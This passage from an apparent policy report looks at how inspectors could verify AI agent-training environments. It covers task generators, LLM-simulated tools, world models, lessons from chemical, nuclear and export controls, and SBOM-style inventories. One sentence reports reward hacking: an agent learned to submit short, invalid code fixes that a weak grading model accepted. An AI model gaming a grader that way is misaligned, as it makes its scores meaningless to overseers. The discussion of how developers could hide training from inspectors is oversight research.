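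Storing a hash of every task takes little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a million of them would fit in 32 megabytes. The tasks themselves may take far more, especially if they need container images, but inspectors can't learn what the model did from the hashes alone. Repairing a task also changes its hash, so if a developer corrected a grader between two training runs, as DeepSeek might after its audits, the inventory would need both versions.

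Of the three, only *declaring limits* provides information about tasks that don't exist yet. The booking program's limits are obvious from its code, since it can produce only bookings. A language model may ignore its instructions, so the developer would need a separate program to reject any task outside the limits before it is used in training.

The limits would be hard to word. A list of permitted tool names would not have worked for General Agent, because 78 percent of its tools appear in only one family of tasks. A rule that tools may only read and change a simulated database would have permitted all of them, even though the collection would still have trained a model to act in 1,040 different domains. A regime concerned with general agents would probably find it more useful to limit the range of subjects than the tools.

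What a developer should declare depends on how the tasks are generated. For a seeded program, declaring the generator, its version, the seeds and the difficulty levels should be enough. For a model-written collection, the developer should keep the tasks and declare their hashes, together with the instructions that produced them. If generation continues during training, the developer should also declare limits beforehand and add each task's hash before its first use. A weakness of all three rules is that they cover only the generators and tasks the developer chooses to declare.

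### The generator is evidence too

The system that generates environments often shows their purpose more plainly than any single environment does. It is also easier to inspect, because it is one conspicuous thing, while thousands of small environments may be tedious to read. General Agent instructs its synthesizer to pick a new subject, invent tools for it and make the tasks progressively harder. A developer who wanted a narrow tool would have little reason to write those instructions. A system for producing a thousand unrelated tasks is strong evidence that somebody wanted breadth, even though any one of those tasks, such as booking a spa visit, would be weak evidence of a general agent.

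Running the generator also leaves traces. EnvScaler used about 1.8 million tokens per environment, or roughly 350 million for all 191, mostly for testing. If a developer pays another company for the models, this usage appears on its bill. If it runs its own models, there should be records of the computing time and logs from the sandboxes where the agents built and tested their work.

The generator can be easy to miss, however. A seeded program may be only a few dozen lines long. A model-based generator may consist of an ordinary coding agent and some pages of instructions, and the agent alone would attract no attention. A developer may also have bought or downloaded a finished collection and never had the generator, so its absence proves little.

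When the generator is available, the inspector can run it to produce a new sample of tasks, though these won't match the originals. If the sample includes office work, web research and software repair but the developer declared only arithmetic tasks, the developer should have to explain why the other kinds are missing from the declaration.

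## Simulated tools and learned world models in place of sandboxes

A generated environment is usually still a program that an inspector can run. But a developer can also train an agent without working tools, by having a second language model read each tool call and write a plausible reply. A related method uses a *world model*, a network trained to predict the result of an action, such as the next frame of a video game. Either method can replace a sandbox and the software inside it.

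### A flight booking with no airline behind it

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, describe a simple version called Simia. They give OpenAI's o4-mini model a prompt with descriptions of the tools, the format of their replies, one sample rollout and the conversation so far. The model writes each tool's reply and, at the end, grades the task 1 if it judges it complete and 0 otherwise. In one example, an agent requests an airline customer's profile. The simulator has no such record, so it invents an e-mail address, a date of birth and a credit card.

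In the invented exchange below, an agent has to book two seats from Oslo to Rome.

| Agent's call | Simulator's reply | What a program with a database would do |
|---|---|---|
| `search_flights("Oslo", "Rome", "3 May")` | Flight R204, $180, 1 seat left | Look up the flight and return the stored number of seats |
| `book_flight("R204", seats=2)` | Booked: 2 seats, $360 | Compare 2 with the stored 1 and refuse |

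The second reply contradicts the first. A program would store the number of seats in its database, but here the number appears only in the text of the conversation, and the simulator has to apply it from there. If the first reply hadn't mentioned seats, the number would have been undefined. A grader that reads only the conversation might also reward this booking, although a real airline would have rejected it.

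The exchange still counts as agentic if the inspector treats the simulator's input text as the environment's state, since there may be no other state.

### How often simulators get the state wrong

Song and colleagues, who built EnvScaler's programmed environments, say that simulated ones hallucinate, are inconsistent and have no persistent state. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in seven leading models from several companies. For each of 400 tool calls, they gave the model the complete state and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's reply and the new state. They compared the answers with what the real program did.

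The models got the state right at least 97 percent of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. For calls that changed five or more fields, the six models with published figures were right 3 to 12 percent of the time. A flight booking could easily change that many, including the seats left, the customer's reservations, the payment record and the time of the last update.

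The agent would not see many of these errors. When four of the models failed on calls that changed at least three fields, they still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64 percent of the time. However, the test was strict, because the models ran without step-by-step reasoning and had to match the correct result exactly, even for timestamps that no model could have predicted. Newer models may also do better.

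Errors can also grow during training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) uses the term "hallucination drift" for simulator replies that become less and less like those of any real system when an agent tries things the simulator never learned about. One remedy is to back the simulator with a database, which an inspector could also read.

### How simulator-trained agents do with working tools

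Despite these errors, agents trained with simulators often do well on working software. Li and colleagues tested theirs on τ²-Bench, where the airline and retail tools are real programs. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights scored 23.8 percent at first, 49.3 after imitating simulated rollouts, and 51.0 after reinforcement learning with the simulator. On an office-work test, another small Qwen model went from 19.2 to 42.6 and then 49.6 after the same two steps. Most of the gain on both tests came from imitation. The simulator's prompts included sample rollouts similar to the airline and retail tests.

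Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained a model specifically to simulate environments. Their system, DreamGym, predicts what the agent will see next and whether it has earned a reward. They used it to train three small models, then tested them in the original environments: an online shop, household chores and a set of realistic websites. The table shows success rates, in percent, averaged over the three models after training with GRPO.

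| Where the agent trained | Agent's steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld (chores) | WebArena-Lite (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| Simulator only | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| Simulator, then original environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

Training only in simulation nearly matched training in the original shop, but did worse on chores and better on the websites. The websites are a weak comparison because they can't be reliably reset between attempts, which made ordinary reinforcement learning there almost useless. The zero in the table is also slightly misleading, since the simulator had learned from recordings of agents in real environments.

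To train software-repair agents without running the software, *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept a simple sandbox for viewing and editing files, but used one model to predict what programs would print and another to write the test report and the score. Both models had access to the correct fix, which was hidden from the agent. In final tests run in real containers, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights rose from 6.2 to 52.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified after imitation, and to 55.0 percent after reinforcement learning. In a direct comparison, imitating 5,700 rollouts from the simulator gave 52.2 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for the same number from real containers.

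The method also let them use 16,600 tasks from 3,763 code projects without building container images for them, so an inspector who searched for such images would find none.

### Instructions that make a simulator useful

The largest of these projects is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained simulators on more than 10 million recorded rollouts from command lines, phones, websites and other real environments. The team then used its larger simulator to train a smaller agent on office and database tools. In some runs, the simulator also received detailed instructions about each environment's hidden state and the errors to introduce.

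| Test with real tools | Before training | Simulator without detailed instructions | Simulator with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

Without the instructions, the agent barely improved on one test and got slightly worse on the other. The complaint about missing state is therefore justified, but a developer can partly fix the problem by writing the state down.

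For web research, the team went further and invented whole worlds, such as one with a 2029 ranking of fictional smartphones, so the agent had to search for answers it couldn't already know. Its score on real web research rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained on a live search engine. Because the simulator was instructed to leave full answers out of its search results, the agent learned to open more pages, which an inspector could have predicted from reading those instructions. It went from 2.5 pages per rollout to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search went down to 1.5.

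Training on the live web would probably leave bills for paid searches, and simulated search removes these too. *ZeroSearch* (2025) likewise replaces the search engine with a language model during training.

### Learned worlds made of video

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Dreamer 4 then practised inside its own predictions of the game. One network predicted the next frames, chose the mouse and keyboard actions, and estimated the reward.

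In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 one-hour attempts and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent that was built on Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Practice in Dreamer 4's predicted world was useful even though that world takes account of only the last 9.6 seconds and inventory items sometimes turn into something else. An inspector would find no copy of the game used for training and no separate grader, because the world, the player and the reward are all in one set of weights.

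World models are also becoming consumer products, so access to one is weak evidence of agent training. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a model that turns text and images into photorealistic worlds that people can explore in real time. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on 18 November 2026 that Google was opening the model to eligible subscribers.

### Which evidence survives

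A simulator removes much of what an inspector would normally examine, but training still needs tool descriptions, replies and scores.

| Usual evidence | With a simulator | What to read instead |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | None, or a simple sandbox for files | The starting state in the simulator's prompt |
| Network rule | Irrelevant, because the tools reach nothing | The tool descriptions, which may include web search or e-mail |
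| Application code | None | The simulator's instructions and weights |
| Final state of a database | Often none | The saved conversation |
| Grader | Still present, often as a model | Its prompt, its version and the correct answers it can see |

Network rules could be especially misleading, because a developer could truthfully report that its training machines had no internet access while using a simulator to train the agent to search the web.

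The simulator's prompt is probably the best substitute for the missing software, and it can be easier to read than code. The Qwen Team's example prompt for command-line work would be hard to mistake for a customer-service chatbot's. It identifies the model as "a Terminal World Model", lists the keys the agent can press, and describes the imaginary computer's operating system and installed programs. It also requires one installation to fail because the disk is full.

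The weights are less informative. Simia used an ordinary commercial model, which anyone might have for other reasons. A specialized simulator is better evidence, but it has uses besides training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes agents that use a simulator to predict the result of an action before taking it, partly to avoid catastrophic mistakes.

Simulators also use a lot of computing power. If 100,000 rollouts each contain ten tool calls, the simulator has to write a million replies. As with generated environments, bills or server logs should record this work. The logs would show an unusual pattern in which each model's output becomes the other's input.

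Rerunning a simulator is no more reliable than rerunning a model that writes tasks. The same booking might succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the saved conversations are the only exact record of the environment the agent encountered.

### Why a list of sandboxes is not enough

Simulators arguably still play a minor role. About 95 percent of the agent tasks that DeepSeek listed for its V3.2 model used real tools. Simulation can also take a lot of compute, since the Qwen Team used a simulator with 397 billion weights to train an agent with 35 billion. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) argues that coding agents still need environments that execute code, but its method doesn't use containers, so a list of container images would miss that training too.

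Agents can also learn to exploit errors in simulated scores. When Sun and colleagues used a grading model that didn't reason before scoring, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the grader accepted. Errors in the simulated tools' replies mattered less, because the agent could often recover from them on a later turn.

These weaknesses limit what agents can learn from simulators, but ignoring simulators would still be unsafe. An inventory limited to sandboxes would cover much of today's training, but it would give developers a reason to switch to simulators, and the software-repair results suggest that some could do so without losing much. The inventory should therefore cover anything that responds to an agent's actions during training, whether it is a program, a language model or a world model.

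For a simulator, the developer should declare:

- the model that writes the replies, with a hash of its weights, or its exact version if another company hosts it;
- the tool descriptions, the prompt and any instructions for individual tasks;
- where the state is kept, which could be the conversation, a database or the network itself;
- the recordings the simulator learned from, if the developer trained it;
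- the grader, and whether the same model also writes the replies.

The developer should also keep the conversations. Storing all of them could be costly, so a regulator might accept hashes of the full set plus the text of a random sample, as long as the inspector chooses the sample.

Training the simulator itself needs a separate rule. The Qwen Team trained a model to predict an environment's next reply, one prediction at a time and without tools. The same model then did better as an agent, with its score rising from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a test of function calling. Single predictions don't meet the two-part definition, so a developer could truthfully describe this as training a forecasting tool. A regulator could cover this case by requiring developers to declare any training of a general language model on records of agents' actions and their results.

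## What chemical, nuclear and export controls teach about declaring items

A rule that covers generators and simulators as well as ordinary environments would require developers to declare a great deal. Governments have long experience with such rules. They declare toxic chemicals, uranium and plutonium to international inspectors, and many require companies to get a license before exporting certain software. In the best-known failures, undeclared items were kept elsewhere while the declared ones were largely in order.

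### Three schedules of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 member countries in December 2025, according to the arms-control institute SIPRI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. The treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full, sorts the most important chemicals into three lists called schedules.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 consists mainly of weapon ingredients that industry also uses in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are common in large-scale manufacturing. Each category has one threshold for declaring a site and usually a higher one for routine inspections.

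| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Inspections possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 grams a year | 100 grams a year |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, combined | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
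| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Countries file declarations every year, covering both past and planned activity. They must declare a Schedule 2 site if it exceeded the threshold in any of the last three years or is expected to in the next one, so a company can't avoid declaration by pausing production for a year. If a Schedule 2 or 3 site plans an additional activity after the annual declaration, the country must report it at least five days before the activity starts.

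The last two rows of the table cover plants that make no scheduled chemicals. The UK government (2016) tells companies that such plants are relevant because their production capabilities are versatile. A regulator of AI training could likewise require developers to declare the systems that generate environments, even if every environment generated so far was harmless.

Two thresholds would also suit environments, because many developers could file a short declaration while inspectors visited only a few. It would make more sense to base the thresholds on the number of training rollouts, since each one uses some computing power. The amount of stored software would not work, because a developer can copy a taskset with almost no effort and use one copy for a million rollouts, whereas making ten tonnes of an ingredient takes a factory.

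Advance notice would work badly too. Software like the verifiers library can change several times a day, so requiring five days' notice of every change would halt work. Instead, the training software would have to record software versions automatically at the start of each run.

### Routine visits and an unused right

Routine inspections check whether a declaration is accurate. For Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice and can stay up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 sites, it selects locations partly at random, gives 120 hours' notice and stays no more than 24 hours. The treaty also limits how many inspections a country's Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals can receive each year. The combined limit is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such declared sites would get at most eight.

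Inspectors also look for chemicals that the site didn't declare, and can take samples to find them. The visits therefore partly test whether a country's declarations are complete, but only at sites it has already declared.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for everywhere else. Any member can request one at any location in another member country, which may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. That country can shield unrelated secrets but can't refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request.

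No country has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed this, and Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) described the right as still unused in June 2026. The OPCW has instead sent ad hoc missions to Syria, the United Kingdom and other countries. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that governments tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The right may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure that from the number of requests.

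Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that, under an AI treaty, unusual patterns of computer use should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A similar trigger for environments could be a large gap between the rollouts a developer declared and the sandbox time it was billed for. Notice periods would have to be much shorter, or the evidence preserved in advance, because a developer could rewrite a folder of graders in minutes. Chemicals are harder to remove, and in Syria OPCW inspectors detected a chemical warfare agent in decaying barrels buried in soil.

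### A ban based on purpose

The schedules determine which chemicals are subject to routine declaration, but they don't define a chemical weapon. Under the treaty, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for one is a chemical weapon unless it is both intended for a permitted purpose and of a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the test of intent the "general purpose criterion" and the test of type and quantity the "principle of consistency".

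Chlorine shows why the treaty needs this definition. It is on none of the schedules, and waterworks use it every day. But anyone who releases it to kill people has used a chemical weapon, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented.

Adding dangerous items to a control list takes time. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not include the Novichok agents until June 2020. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, but the special limits and declaration requirements for Schedule 1 chemicals did not yet apply.

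The new entries mostly describe families of chemicals, so a chemist can't escape them by slightly lengthening a carbon chain. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* reproduces the criteria for adding a chemical to Schedule 1, one of which is that its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already listed. Describing families would matter even more in a list of environments, because a hash identifies only an exact copy. An entry could cover, for instance, any environment in which a model gives commands to a real or simulated computer.

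The principle of consistency is probably the most useful idea for an inspector, who can apply it without knowing anyone's intent. For example, a thousand unrelated office environments would be hard to reconcile with training a tool that only formats spreadsheets.

Purpose is harder to judge for AI than for chemicals. Poisoning people is very different from disinfecting water, but a broad coding assistant and a general agent may differ only in degree. A tool-only regime would have to specify how much breadth and independence it allows, or developers couldn't know whether their purpose was legal.

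### Nuclear accounts and the discovery in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors can use arithmetic that has no equivalent in chemical inspections of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Much of this work checks the accounts of uranium and plutonium:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

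Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. This could be a measurement error, so they compare the gap with the known uncertainty of their instruments. They also compare it with 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

A country's nuclear material accounts can balance even when they omit a whole weapons program. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that it had secretly been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had generally seen only the parts where Iraq kept its declared material.

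This discovery made the difference between *correctness* and *completeness* central to nuclear inspections. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. Another example came in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the declared material indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times, and that its declaration was therefore incomplete.

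In 1997 the IAEA approved the model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to add to their existing safeguards agreements. Countries that adopt it have to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for tiny particles of nuclear material.

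An inventory of environments should be similarly broad and include generators, simulators, harnesses and rented sandboxes. The inspector could also check the declared items for signs of undeclared ones, such as a configuration file that names a taskset missing from the inventory.

Software has no mass to balance, though, and no particles for a swab to pick up. The nearest substitute would be an account of rollouts:

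rollouts unexplained = rollouts started − (used in training + discarded + kept for other purposes)

If a sandbox supplier recorded 130,000 rollouts and the developer's logs accounted for 128,000, the developer would have to explain the other 2,000. But a transcript, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so a developer could use the same one to train several models. It could also run rollouts on machines that appear in neither set of records. Time on AI chips is harder to hide, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that propose verifying AI agreements with special hardware in data centers.

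### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons program. Inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad. SIPRI notes that people thought the program was gone by 2016.

In May 2026, the OPCW reported in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that it still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. That month, its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile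 purge* (2026).

The OPCW had been questioning the declaration since 2014, so it already knew that something was probably missing. It began making much more progress after the government changed in December 2024 and the new authorities gave it access to sites, former weapons experts and dozens of boxes of documents. This is a reason for inspectors of AI developers to interview engineers and protect whistleblowers instead of relying only on files.

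The report also describes a failure to preserve evidence. Syria's military opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location. A regulator could require developers to keep their environments and logs for several years, but deleting logs is easier than moving cylinders and may leave less evidence.

### Watching the factory gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors can also watch a place that every controlled item has to pass through. Under a 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, up to thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the inspectors spent thirteen years checking every truck that left the factory to make sure none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

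The factory legally made another missile, the SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage, so the inspectors had to tell two kinds of missile apart. They could measure and X-ray large containers. They didn't need a full account of what happened inside the factory.

In AI training, the closest thing to this gate is the connection that carries finished rollouts and rewards to the program that updates the weights. Monitoring it might be less intrusive than searching every disk, though the rollouts contain valuable secrets.

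A missile factory has few exits large enough for a missile, but a developer can open a new network connection in seconds or train a copy of the model in another data center. Monitoring one data center's connections would therefore be useful only if the inspector had good reason to believe that no other large training cluster was involved.

### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what can happen when governments put code on a control list. About forty countries use it to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments were buying commercial spyware, they added an entry on *intrusion software*. The term roughly means software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to extract data, change it, or make a program run instructions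 supplied from outside.

The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The drafters wanted to reach companies that sold spyware without making it illegal for a victim to carry an infected laptop across a border.

Security researchers objected that the wording described much of their own work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing code that gets past a program's protections. Explaining that code to a software maker in another country could count as exporting controlled knowledge, and waiting for a license would leave users exposed for longer. The United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, received hundreds of mostly critical comments, and went back to renegotiate.

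In 2017 the members exempted knowledge shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the entry on software, partly to protect ordinary updates. The United States put its rule into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

A list of agentic environments could cause the same trouble, because evaluators need them too. The Wassenaar members partly solved the problem by adding exceptions based on purpose. A regulator of environments should write such exceptions before the list takes effect, and should consult the people who build and test agents, who are the most likely to notice when a definition covers too much.

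The comparison has limits. Wassenaar has no international inspectors. Its controls apply when something crosses a border, and they generally exempt software that is already public. A tool-only regime with a similar exemption would not cover any of the 365,000 tasks in Prime Intellect's July release. Eight years is also far too long, since environments and the software that runs them can change every week.

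### Choosing between a list, a threshold and a purpose test

The table applies three simple rules to examples from earlier chapters. The threshold of 10,000 training rollouts is invented, and the answers are judgments.

| Activity | On a list of named environments? | More than 10,000 training rollouts? | Meant to produce a general agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on TMax, 128,000 rollouts | Yes, if someone has added it | Yes | Possibly |
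| Training on newly generated office tasks, 102,000 rollouts | No | Yes | Probably |
| Training on reading questions in a sandbox, 9,600 rollouts | No | No | Unclear |
| Imitating 4,417 saved conversations | No | No | Possibly |
| Testing a tool on Terminal-Bench 2 | Yes | No | No |

A list of environment names works worst, because it misses newly generated environments and flags harmless tests. A list of environment families would catch more training but would still flag those tests.

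*A threshold* is easier to apply and exempts small projects, but it can miss training that matters. Training on the reading questions falls just below the limit, even though it greatly improved a small model's ability to work with a computer. Developers could also split a large run into smaller ones, so the regulator would have to add up all the training that contributed to a model. It would also have to count transcripts the model was trained to imitate.

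Lowering the threshold would help only if inspectors could find the smaller runs. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new methods used in two large models took less computing power to develop than eight high-end AI chips provide. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. The estimate covers research into training methods, but small agent-training runs would be similarly easy to hide.

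*A purpose test* is the only one of the three that could cover all the training, including methods not yet invented, and it would exclude the Terminal-Bench test. But it produces the most uncertain answers, and developers can't fill in a form whose only question is whether their intentions are good.

The chemical treaty uses all three tests, each for a different job, and a tool-only regime could do the same. Purpose would determine what is forbidden, families of environments would determine what developers have to declare, and the number of rollouts would determine whom inspectors visit. If a regulator could use only one test, purpose would be the best basis for the ban but a poor basis for routine inspections.

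### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

No combination of these tests would prove that a declaration was complete, so someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in 1963 while negotiating a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

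The OPCW's members made a similar judgment about Syria this year. They had suspended its voting rights in 2021 and required it to resolve every question about its declaration before getting them back. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council take account of partial progress instead. The Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", although 19 of 26 long-standing questions had still been open in May, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports. The decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

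The Council's choice was defensible because the new government was helping inspectors find what the old one had hidden. Inspectors could tell the Council how many questions remained, but they couldn't tell it whether cooperation was a good enough reason to restore a country's rights.

For AI, Daley suggests deciding in advance how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how quickly. In a tool-only regime, the government that adopts the regime should make these decisions, or the member countries should if it is a treaty. Inspectors would advise on what is technically possible. Developers should be able to comment but shouldn't set the standard for their own inspections.

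Setting the standard early would also make it harder for opponents to keep raising it. Daley warns that opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement can't be verified. Governments may then demand more access, which exposes more secrets and makes the other side less willing to cooperate. The same could happen with inspections of environments, because environments can reveal a developer's training priorities.

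## Writing an environment inventory on the model of a software bill of materials

Developers would need a standard form for declaring their environments. Software companies already use a similar form, the *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components in a machine-readable format. When someone finds a security flaw in a common library, an organization with these lists can search them for the library instead of asking every supplier. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in the technical documentation of products with digital elements.

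An environment inventory could use the format of a software bill of materials, but a complete one would be harder to get, because a developer that had broken a tool-only rule would have a strong reason to hide an environment. A software supplier usually has little reason to hide a library from its customers.

### The minimum elements of July 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partners, mostly other countries' security agencies, replaced a 2021 American standard with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). This non-binding guidance sets out 17 data fields and several rules for using them. The last column below shows how an environment inventory could use the most relevant parts.

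| Element | What CISA asks for | Possible use for environments |
|---|---|---|
| Component hash | A hash of the component's executable file, and the method used | Identify the exact grader or harness |
| Author signature | A digital signature from whoever wrote the list | Tie the developer to its declaration |
| Generation context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the software was built | Separate records made during training from later reconstructions |
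| Coverage | Every component, including the components of components | Reveal the libraries and tasksets behind an environment |
| Unknown information | Whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld | Separate poor record-keeping from secrecy |

The coverage rule lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which is a large gap for this purpose. A list that follows the guidance could omit prompts, task data and the instructions for a judging model. In the watercolour project, for example, it could omit the 178 rated paintings that helped determine the reward, because they were images. A regulator would have to require such files explicitly.

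CISA's advice on copied code would be more useful. If a programmer copies code from another project, the bill of materials can list it as a modified version with a link to the original. An environment inventory that did the same would show an inspector that an unfamiliar taskset was an edited copy of a public one.

CISA also wants a new list for every version of a program. It acknowledges that this could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer of cloud software, which changes very often, and suggests that automatic snapshots could help. Snapshots would also suit environments, which change just as quickly.

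### Reinforcement learning in the formats for AI

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems, to be used in addition to the ordinary software list. The 50 elements are grouped into seven clusters: metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. They include no entry for reinforcement-learning environments or graders.

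The element called "model training properties" comes closest. It covers every stage of training, and its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback and GRPO. But a developer could complete it by linking to a document containing the sentence "we used GRPO". An inspector would learn how the developer turned scores into weight changes, but not what earned a high score.

The dataset elements would cover part of an environment. They record a dataset's content, hash and origin, and whether it is for training or evaluation. For synthetic data, they also record how it was created, so a developer could name a task generator there. A taskset's prompts and starting files would fit, but the actions available to the model would not. The grader wouldn't fit either, because the element for related software covers programs that create or maintain the dataset, such as labelling tools. The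 infrastructure cluster doesn't cover the actions or the grader, since it lists what the finished system needs to run.

The working group considered a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which it thought might matter more as agents develop, but decided against it. The group noted that countries may handle the subject differently, including through safety requirements. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which describes part of a rival format, includes an optional field for autonomy, but that field would describe the finished system and would not record anything about training.

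The two dominant file formats for software bills of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to describe a model in the format. One field records the general approach to learning, and "reinforcement-learning" is one of its five values. The guide defines this as an agent learning by interacting with an environment, but it describes no field for naming the environment.

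Even the approach field is unreliable. The guide's example for the language model Qwen-7B gives the approach as "supervised", while another example for the same model lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among its tuning methods. An inspector who searched such records for the value "reinforcement-learning" would miss this model.

CycloneDX has a section called "formulation", which describes how someone made a product. It can list container images, libraries and hardware, and arrange them into workflows with inputs, steps and outputs. The guide's example identifies a container used for training by its SHA-256 hash, and a developer could list a sandbox image the same way. Organizations can also add their own properties, so a developer could put a full environment record into CycloneDX today. Other people's software wouldn't be able to interpret the added properties until developers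 agreed on names for them.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, leaves the description of training almost entirely to free text. Its *informationAboutTraining* field mentions reinforcement learning as an example of what an author might describe, but an author could write a page or a single word. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a working group deliberately kept the AI fields simple, reducing 103 candidates to 36 after practitioners objected to drafts that asked for information most organizations don't keep. Some practitioners also wanted fields for configuration and deployment, which the group postponed to version 3.1.

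The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 appeared in January 2026. According to Bennet's *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, it adds entries for AI agents, prompts and document retrieval. An agent entry could show an inspector that a system contains an agent, which would be a useful lead, but a rule about training would still need entries for the environments.

### Who signs, and how the steps connect

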